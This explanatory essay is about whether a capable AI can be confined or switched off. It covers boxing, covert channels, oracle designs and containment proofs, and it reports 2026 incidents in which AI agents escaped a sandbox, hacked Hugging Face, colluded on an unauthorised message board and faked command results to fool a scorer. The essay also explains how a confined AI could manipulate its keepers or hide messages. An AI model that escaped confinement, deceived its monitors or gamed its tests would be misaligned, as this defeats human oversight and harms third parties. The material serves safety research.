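# Could a capable AI be held in a digital prison? Confinement, isolation, manipulated keepers and the off-switch

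## The proposal to lock up a dangerous AI, and its terms

In AI safety, confinement means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have approved. Writers also call this containment or boxing. A channel is any route by which information or influence passes between the system and the outside, such as a network cable, a screen that displays answers, or a technician who reads those answers and acts on them. Isolation is the strict form of confinement, in which almost no information passes in or out. An off-switch is any means by which people can stop an AI from running, such as a button, a command or cutting the power. A keeper is a person with the power to release a confined AI, widen its access or switch it off.

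Many people who hear that an advanced AI might be dangerous reply that somebody could lock it in a computer or unplug it. In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Barack Obama laughed and recommended having "somebody close to the power cord". Scribner's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people "always have something to stop them". The science writer Brian Clegg made the point more carefully in a review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines far more capable than people. He thought Bostrom had neglected ways to pull the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". The reading-group post *Superintelligence 13* quotes this review alongside the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects engineers to keep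 correcting AI systems as they correct other machines and finds it hard to imagine how a system would lock them out.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the suggestion needs four premises, though people who make it usually mention only the first two:

1. If an AI system became dangerous, the people running it would notice in time.
2. They could then confine it or switch it off.
3. They would do so.
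4. Once confined or switched off, the system could do no serious harm.

If all four hold, even a dangerous AI poses no great threat. The argument is good for most machines and has some force for the AI systems of 2026. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. He described a cut-off at that scale by saying, "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same across the world "an almost impossible thing to do".

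Monitoring may not catch a dangerous AI in time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested its automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each. By Scribner's account, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time. Anthropic's researchers designed the attacks for the test, so the figures don't estimate how much ordinary misbehaviour goes undetected, but they do show that a working monitor can still miss a lot.

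Vermeer doubts that a company would use a kill switch, even one that was trivial to build, because shutting down a product costs money and helps competitors. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out to Hall that people have to decide when to use the switch, possibly before they have all the information.

Critics of the argument make three replies. The first is that operators who believe they have confined an AI may be wrong, because a computer system has more ways in and out than its builders know about. The second is that isolation is either useless or wrong. An AI that can't communicate with anyone does no useful work, so its owners always have a reason to relax the isolation slightly. If the system has experiences, isolating it might also wrong it in something like the way solitary confinement wrongs a prisoner. The third is that a clever AI could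 manipulate its keeper, which means changing the keeper's decisions by deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses rather than by giving good reasons. The entry on boxing at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, centres on whether people can keep the system from interacting with the world and whether they can keep it from convincing them to let it out.

Whether a dangerous AI can be held depends largely on what makes it dangerous. If the danger is its skill at breaking into computers or influencing people, it may be able to use the same skill against its keepers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) develop this point for emergency shutdowns in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University. A shutdown may fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the monitoring against its owners, or because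 officials don't agree quickly enough that anything is wrong. A capable adversary would try to cause all of these failures at once, by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and feeding them false logs. Additional safeguards therefore protect less against such an adversary than against accidents, which are unlikely to cause all of these failures together.

### How a present-day AI runs

An AI model in storage is a set of files. These contain the weights, an enormous quantity of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the program that uses them predicts text and carries out tasks well. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed. To run the model, operators load the weights onto chips in a data centre, a building full of servers. They do this many times, so a popular model runs as a large number of simultaneous copies, rather than as one object in one place like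 a machine in a locked room. Each conversation or task is a separate session with its own record of what has happened so far. Ending one session doesn't stop the others, and the files remain even after every session has ended.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them secret and sell access over the internet or license the model to customers. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a given system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could train it.

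More and more of these systems work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. Developers commonly run this loop in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment cut off from other systems except where the developers allow access. That access makes the agent useful. An agent that repairs a website, for example, needs the network and usually credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account. A sandbox is also most likely to fail where access is allowed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

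"The AI" may mean the stored weights, one running copy, or an agent in the middle of a job, and a plan that deals with one of these can leave the others untouched. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented capacity in another company's data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. The company that built the original model has no operational control over the altered agent or the machines it runs on. The firm that does have control sees only falsified logs. The agent could be shut down, but not by the people who know that something is wrong.

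Clegg's idea of shutting off the power station is no better as a quick remedy. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and on-site backup power kept them running. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that, under current law, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They reach this conclusion even though they assume the AI cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else, which favours the authorities.

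### Restricting, isolating, pausing, switching off, deleting

People use "shut it down" for measures that differ a good deal in what they stop and in what they leave behind.

| Measure | What the operators do | Can they reverse it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | Withdraw some tools, credentials or network routes, or slow the system down | Yes, by restoring them | A running system with fewer powers |
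| Isolating | Close almost every channel | Yes, by reopening channels | A running system that can reach almost nothing |
| Pausing | Halt activity and keep the unfinished work | Yes, and the task resumes where it stopped | The weights and the saved state of the task |
| Switching off | End the running copies | Yes, by starting new copies, though unsaved work is lost | The weights, ready to run again |
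| Deleting the weights | Erase the stored numbers | No, unless another copy exists | Nothing to run, if the operators found every copy |

Deletion is the only measure meant to be final, and it works only if the operators delete every copy, including backups, customers' licensed copies and stolen ones. If the weights have been published, the developer cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Switching an AI off is more like closing a program than destroying it, so operators lose little by doing it, and anyone with access can easily undo it. Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done. Money it has transferred is not returned, and a program it has planted on another company's server keeps running.

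Keepers will use a measure sooner if they can easily reverse it. Someone who can undo a decision in an hour needs much less certainty than someone about to erase a product that cost a fortune to train. OpenAI's emergency procedure relies on pausing, which is reversible. An automated monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It would be hard to defend a rule that required them to delete the AI under the same uncertainty.

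In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would write similar steps into law. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Lieu describes the intended order as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill also requires developers to preserve forensic records after an incident, which is hard to reconcile with deleting a system that has misbehaved, since its weights may be the best evidence of why it did. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. By late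 November Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress took over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Engineers can also design the off-switch so that a system stops unless somebody keeps it running. Nitzberg suggests making every data-centre chip require a regular signal, perhaps once a minute, to operate, so that a keeper could stop the system by doing nothing. However, the scheme needs such chips almost everywhere, and whoever sends the signal becomes the new weak point.

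### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

All the measures so far target what a system can do. Bostrom calls this family capability control, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Danaher, 2014) describes it as limiting the AI so that it cannot threaten people, whatever its motivations. One method is boxing. Another is stunting, which deliberately restricts a system's abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set limit. Bostrom also includes incentive methods, which arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest.

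The alternative is motivation selection, which EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines as influencing what the AI wants to do. Developers might write in goals or rules directly, give the system only modest ambitions, specify a procedure for working out good values, or enhance a mind whose motives are already acceptable. For example, if an agent handles a company's accounts, taking away its power to make payments limits what it can do, whereas training it not to want to steal shapes its motives and leaves it able to pay the bills.

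A limit on capability can work even when nobody understands the system's motives, but it has to withstand everything the system can try, and it makes the system less useful. A system with good motives would not need to be confined, but good motives are hard to confirm, because a system with bad ones would have reason to behave well while it was being observed. Off-switches involve both approaches. The switch itself is a limit on capability, but whether a capable system leaves it alone depends on its motives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this question mathematically. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating its operators.

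Some doubt that capability control achieves much even when it works. *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that boxing, stunting and tripwires only delay a superintelligence, and that a careless developer elsewhere will eventually run an unconfined one that overtakes it. The same post allows that this may be too gloomy, since a confined system might do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable position. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the emphasis on giving AI systems the right values. He argues that people trust their neighbours because shared institutions keep the peace between them, and that it matters more for AI systems to belong to such institutions.

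### From Turing to Bostrom

The idea of the off-switch is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing considered machines that might come to think better than people. In a passage quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, he conceded that humans might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he remained anxious and said that even then the species ought to feel greatly humbled. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity, and argued that it could design still better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers begins *The Singularity* with this argument. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confining such a mind was impractical. In the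 following decade Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded some volunteer keepers to let it out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas together in 2014 and recommended capability control only as a supplement to good motives, arguing that confinement grows weaker as the system inside gets better at finding flaws in it.

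## Whether a useful system can be sealed off completely

Engineers faced the problem of confinement decades before there was a dangerous AI to confine. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) illustrates it with a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, such as a firm that puts its payroll through another company's tax software. The program has to read the data to do its job, but the customer doesn't want it to pass anything on to the program's owner. Lampson noticed that leaks are harder to deal with than mistakes, because a customer who gets wrong results can show them to somebody and demand compensation, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign that it has happened.

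### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorted leaks by the channel that carries them. Storage channels are files and other records that the confined program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels carry things that somebody outside is meant to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's work. The program's owner has to see the bill, so its figures could hold a message. Covert channels are routes that can carry information although nobody designed them to. For instance, a program affects how busy the computer is, and another program on the same machine may be able to detect this. The effect can be slight and noisy, but Lampson argued that a message can still get through reliably, though perhaps slowly, as long as the effect isn't zero.

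Lampson first considered total isolation, a rule that forbids the confined program to call any other program. That would be enough, but he thought it "quite impractical". Nearly every program relies on the operating system, the software that manages the machine, and even innocent-looking requests to it can leak data. He therefore let a confined program call other programs as long as the customer either trusted them or confined them too. The customer has to trust the operating system, so its developers must list every channel that runs through it and block each one. Lampson believed they could, but he admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Looking for malfunctions won't find them all, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert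 Channels*.

Even a known channel can be hard to close. Lampson estimated that bills in a fixed format can carry only a few bits or tens of bits, but getting to zero takes more drastic steps, such as having the customer calculate the bill. To hide a program's effect on the machine's load, the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate pointless activity. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate. In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". To stop programs signalling through delays, the system would have to show each program a clock that depended only on that program's activity. It was unclear whether that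 was possible, because users can also judge time independently of the machine.

In Lampson's problem, a program leaks data to its owner, who is waiting for it. A confined AI may have no such accomplice, so the people most likely to act on what it sends are its own keepers, who receive it through a legitimate channel. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) restated Lampson's problem for AI and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the system.

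Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) later drew up guidelines for confinement software. They wanted a container that guards against information leakage, cyberattacks from within and social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security), while still letting researchers study the system inside. These requirements conflict, because researchers learn about an AI by giving it tasks and watching the results. A capable AI might respond to a test by tampering with the test environment, copying itself onto the internet or talking its developers into something dangerous. Babcock and colleagues therefore promised a "certain level of safety" during research rather than a perfect seal.

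### Chalmers's argument against a leakproof system

Chalmers suggested that people should first create advanced AI inside a virtual world, a simulated environment running on a computer, and observe it there before giving it access to the real one. Ideally nothing would leak out of the simulation. He then argued that a truly leakproof arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

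1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them. At a minimum, they must be able to observe it.
2. Anyone who observes the system receives information from it, and the information affects them.
3. People control whether the system gets further access, for example to the internet or to a robot body.
4. A system far more intelligent than people can work out what would lead them to grant that access, if it can communicate with them or knows enough about them.
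5. Therefore, if such a system wants to get out, it almost certainly will.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they establish very little, because "leak" here covers any information, including a light that shows the machine is on. The step from "some information gets out" to "the system gets out" depends on the fourth premise, which is a claim about how far intelligence can influence people.

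Chalmers supports that premise by noting that such a system could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming days if somebody connected it. He adds that a system that had read human texts could get out without a conversation, by modeling the psychology of the people watching and behaving in whatever way would make them release it. Keepers who want a leakproof system must therefore stop information leaking in as well as out. They should tell the system nothing about people and remove any quirk of the simulated world that hints at a designer. Chalmers thinks even this might fail, because the system could plan for the mere possibility that designers exist. Language models don't meet the condition of knowing nothing about people, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

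The fourth premise is plausible for a system that can hold long conversations with someone who has the power to release it, though how easily people give way in such conversations is a question for experiment. The premise is less plausible when the channel is very narrow. Chalmers assumes that some message would persuade the keeper, but a system limited to yes-or-no answers might understand the keeper's mind perfectly and still find no series of answers that would get the keeper to release it, just as a chess player can understand a position perfectly and have no winning move.

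His practical advice is milder than his conclusion about superintelligence. He thinks people can reasonably expect an initial period with early systems in which they observe the AI without giving it control over anything, and that a virtual world is almost certainly safer than a robot body. However, the computer running the simulation limits how fast and capable the AI inside can be, and simulating a whole physical world in detail would take enormous processing power. A world with simple physics would need less, with the AI's own processing running separately. That separation would also make it harder for the AI to access and improve its own workings.

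### What 20 answers can carry

An oracle is an AI that is allowed only to answer questions. If it may answer only yes or no, each answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each additional answer doubles the number of possible messages, so 20 answers allow 2^20, or 1,048,576. If the oracle may also answer "undetermined", 20 answers allow 3^20, about 3.5 billion. A page of prose with 3,000 characters normally takes 24,000 bits to store, and still carries thousands of bits after compression.

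*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses limiting an oracle to a choice of three answers. Successful manipulation would then take much longer, but each further question would give the oracle another chance to pass on part of a hidden message. Letting it state a probability to three significant figures raises the risk, though the keepers may then need fewer follow-up questions. Three figures allow roughly a thousand values, so one such answer can carry about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers.

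A narrow channel does rule some things out. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, too short for an argument or a working program. A model with 100 gigabytes of weights would need about 25,000 years to send them out at one yes or no per second.

The number of bits in a system's output measures how many messages it can choose from, not what people will do when they receive one. A health ministry might ask an oracle whether a new vaccine is safe, planning to give it to 50 million people if the answer is yes. A false answer of a single bit could cause a catastrophe. The oracle wouldn't have to persuade anyone, because the ministry has already decided to act on the answer.

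A channel is therefore narrow enough to ignore only if the keepers could accept any message or series of messages it can carry, even one chosen by an enemy. The ministry could get closer to that standard by treating a yes as a reason to begin a small trial with independent doctors. A false answer would then do much less damage, but a true one would also be less useful, since the ministry would still have to run the trial. In general, the more people change their plans because of an answer, the more good or harm it can do.

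Answers that people can check partly escape this trade-off. Suppose the keepers ask for the two prime numbers whose product is some very large number. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the primes, and apart from their order there is only one correct pair. If a simple program blocks wrong answers, puts the primes in order and releases the result at a fixed time, the oracle can control only whether it answers correctly. The answer may be thousands of bits long, but the oracle has almost no room to hide a message in it. Without the fixed release time, the oracle could use the delay before its answer as a covert channel. But few of the questions that people would most like to ask a superintelligence have a single answer that a simple program can check.

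### Oracles designed to give less away

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, begins with physical barriers. Developers could put the machine in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker, and give it no moving parts. The paper favours crude barriers over clever ones, since an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs. These measures barely reduce the machine's usefulness if the developers only want answers, but they rule out work that requires acting on the world, and they do not restrict the answers themselves.

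Resetting the oracle after each run makes it harder for it to pursue a plan across many questions. Lampson likewise required that confined programs keep nothing from one use to the next. But because the oracle forgets everything, its keepers must explain a long problem again each time. They could instead withhold information from the oracle, but according to the companion paper, this would probably help less. An intelligent system can infer a great deal from the questions, and the keepers cannot tell how much they have given away.

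The keepers could also test a random sample of answers. They would ask only questions that people could solve given enough time, and choose which answers to check after the oracle had given them all, so that it couldn't save its honest answers for the tests. The companion paper suggests that checking a thousand answers would give a pretty good estimate of how trustworthy the oracle is. That is true of its ordinary behaviour, but if it lies once in 10,000 answers, when a lie is most useful to it, a random check of 1,000 would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including the lie. The method also excludes the questions that people could never answer for themselves, which may be the main reason for building an oracle.

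Another check is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. This works best if their motives differ and none knows what the others want. However, the keepers need several systems to get one answer.

The companion paper concedes that a superintelligent oracle could probably talk its way out, but still argues for building the box. Good physical confinement would leave persuasion as the only means of escape. A safe oracle should also be easier to specify than a safe independent agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an independent agent to have different values, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

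In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate its readers. They assumed, as a worst case, that at least one answer would lead to the oracle's release, that the oracle could find that answer, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer whatever the question.

Their main solution is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The keepers ask it to predict some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and it gives an answer o. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic judge then waits to see what F turns out to be and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only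 afterwards do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to whoever reports the true average. One such rule is minus the squared error. If F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 has an expected score of −25, while an answer of 10 has an expected score of −50.

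This oracle gains nothing from being released, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads its answer. It can earn a reward only when its answer is erased unread, and then there are no readers to manipulate. So it reports its best estimate of what will happen if nobody sees the prediction. It must not know in advance whether its answer will be erased, or it would have no reason to answer well when people will read it.

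Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned its base profit. If the prediction was published, the company earned 70 per cent of its base profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company with a base profit of 6 would earn 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones. A published prediction of 10.5 for this company would have raised its profit to 10.5 and so come true. An oracle trained to make accurate published predictions could therefore learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

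For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often the one people want. If an oracle predicts how many people an epidemic will kill, its users hope to prove the prediction wrong by acting on it. For other questions the design is less accurate, because the oracle describes a world in which nobody has seen its prediction, and its users have seen it. The oracle can also answer only questions that the automatic judge can settle. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment whenever an answer is erased. The keepers can't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and base its answer on what people would do after reading the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning, so its users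 never lose a real answer.

The low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, chooses from a list of answers that the keepers have judged safe. It might pick which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week, and be rewarded according to how well those shares do. People always see its answer, so it suits questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone reading it. It works badly for share tips if investors follow them, because the tip then helps to cause the rise. Scoring some answers requires an extra experiment. If the oracle recommends a research project for funding, the keepers can fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

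Short answers that are safe on their own can be dangerous when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles gain by each supplying half of a message that gets them released. The same could happen with one oracle that cared about its reward over many questions. The design therefore works only if each oracle cares about nothing beyond its next answer, and it is most useful for problems that people can break into small parts and check separately.

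Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities, but also that it wants only the reward its designers specify. Their designs therefore depend on both shaping what the AI wants and limiting what it can do. An oracle whose training had left it with some other goal might try to escape even though escaping earned it no reward. Counterfactual scoring would not restrict such an oracle, though the list of permitted answers still would.

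### The proof that no program can detect every harmful program

Yampolskiy concluded that an AI should never leave its box. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues cite this conclusion in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) and ask whether experts could ever verify that a confined system was harmless enough to let out. They answer with a result from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can work out.

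Their proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish, or halt, while others run for ever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can take every possible program and input and always tell correctly which will happen. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmful programs would solve this unsolvable problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
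2. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. T itself harms nobody while it runs, because it is cut off from the world. So the new program is harmful if T halts and harmless if it doesn't.
4. Give the new program to Harm. Its verdict reveals whether T halts.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

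For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halt if it found one. To judge the new program, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it run. Such a strategy needs a perfect test for harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single procedure handles every case. In the abstract of a first version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle. They narrowed this to "total containment" in the published abstract.

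The proof is correct, but its result is narrower than the title suggests. It rules out a test that works on every program, including programs built to defeat it, but not a correct verdict on a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this about the halting problem and note that engineers already verify restricted kinds of software, for instance in train scheduling. They doubt that this helps with superintelligence, whose programs would be unrestricted and would take the state of the world as input.

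Busy beavers show how hard individual cases can be. These are tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. The best machine known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that it was the champion until 2024, when an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge did so. This case was settled even though no general method can settle such questions for machines of every size.

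A guard can also refuse any program it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that a control strategy must let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, containment is possible, because a guard that refuses every program never lets a harmful one through. A more useful guard would approve the programs it could prove safe, but it would still refuse some harmless ones. The theorem therefore shows that keepers cannot have both perfect safety and the use of every harmless program, which is close to Chalmers's point about usefulness.

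Physical isolation doesn't require a test for harm either. A concrete wall works the same way whatever program runs behind it, and keepers can cut a cable without predicting what the program would have sent. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this when they assume that T harms nobody because it is isolated. Their theorem applies to the decision to open the door, so keepers who leave it shut can ignore it. Keepers who open it can still watch what the program does and block particular actions. In the example above, they could let the program search for its even number indefinitely and stop it when it turned to the harmful step, without predicting whether it would get there. This depends on their recognising the harmful step in time.

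Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people are right to feel confident running billions of programs without a formal guarantee that none will start a nuclear war. In the best case, keepers could use approximate tests to make the error rate as small as they liked, though never zero. The researchers say it is not obvious whether such practical safety extends to a superintelligence, and computability theory cannot settle the question. Even a small error rate would matter more if the system searched for the cases its guards get wrong.

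### Building only systems that are sure to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can test arbitrary AI systems for good behaviour. They propose that developers instead build systems from a small set of components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. Above all, they would require every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

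An ordinary neural network always halts when it produces an output, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, developers could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output. Whether the network can ever produce a harmful output is therefore decidable, but checking is impractical, since an input of just 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second program, the judge, which checks each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless standard answer instead. This makes the system slower and its replies sometimes useless, and the system is only as safe as the judge is reliable. They recognise that the main difficulty is writing the judge, because someone must turn human values into a program.

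Agents make this harder. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of the same work, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a model which always finishes each answer can still run for ever once software puts it in a loop. A step limit restores the guarantee that it will halt, but also prevents the agent from doing anything that takes longer, and the agent can still do plenty of harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues accept that halting makes a system's alignment checkable in principle without making the system aligned. They also note that a judge designed for single outputs may not cover the behaviour of the whole loop. Each command might look harmless while the series does damage, much as two safe five-bit messages can combine into a dangerous one.

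Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting the question to machines that halt does not remove the difficulty. He agrees that anyone with enough time could check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. The search may be hopeless in practice, as it is for chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions. And no algorithm can certify that a safety property holds across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an advanced AI needs this broader guarantee because it may rewrite itself into a configuration that nobody has checked. He also proves that, under certain assumptions about how the system changes, no general method can determine in advance whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next modification.

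That objection is strongest against a system that is free to change itself. Keepers who confine one particular model don't need a certificate for every possible machine, and they can keep its weights fixed. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that lasting certification is possible once a system's behaviour has stopped changing, although he would no longer call such a system general. But even with fixed weights, an agent's behaviour can still change if it writes notes for later sessions or builds new tools. Its keepers could forbid such changes and lose some of the agent's usefulness, or permit them and check the agent again each time.

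## How well confinement has held in practice

Developers in 2026 did not keep their agents in anything like total isolation. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, blocked the open internet for many tasks but still let agents install some software, because the agents could do little work without it. Most of the failures companies disclosed happened in tests of hacking skill. To measure the most a model can do, testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version, which leaves the sandbox as the main safeguard against harm.

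### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report show that many warnings came first.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
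| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Took no action |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious probing of the internal network | Traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An internal service crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found an administrator-level break-in | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
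| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

The leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately had been trading information since May. They repaired the faults they had found and let testing restart, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face had already found the break-in by the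 time of OpenAI's next alert, which came six days after it ended.

OpenAI did not run its monitors for agents' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the monitors it was using in late August, after weeks of studying the incident, so those available in early July might have done worse.

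Switching the model off took several steps. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked up the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that staff had later found. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On the day of the final alert, a different model in a separate test regained administrator access using material the earlier agents had left behind.

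OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the records for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that agents had faked the results of some commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The fakes they saw were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people. However, OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different records, but they are hard to reconcile, and keepers need logs they can trust to judge how much they have missed.

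The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The automatic stop that failed

After July, OpenAI paused training on its latest models, strengthened its sandboxes and introduced its 30-minute rule for pausing after an alarm. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from a sandbox that was supposed to keep it offline. The model had been asked to find the author of a blog post.

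This time detection was quick. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the new rule allowed.

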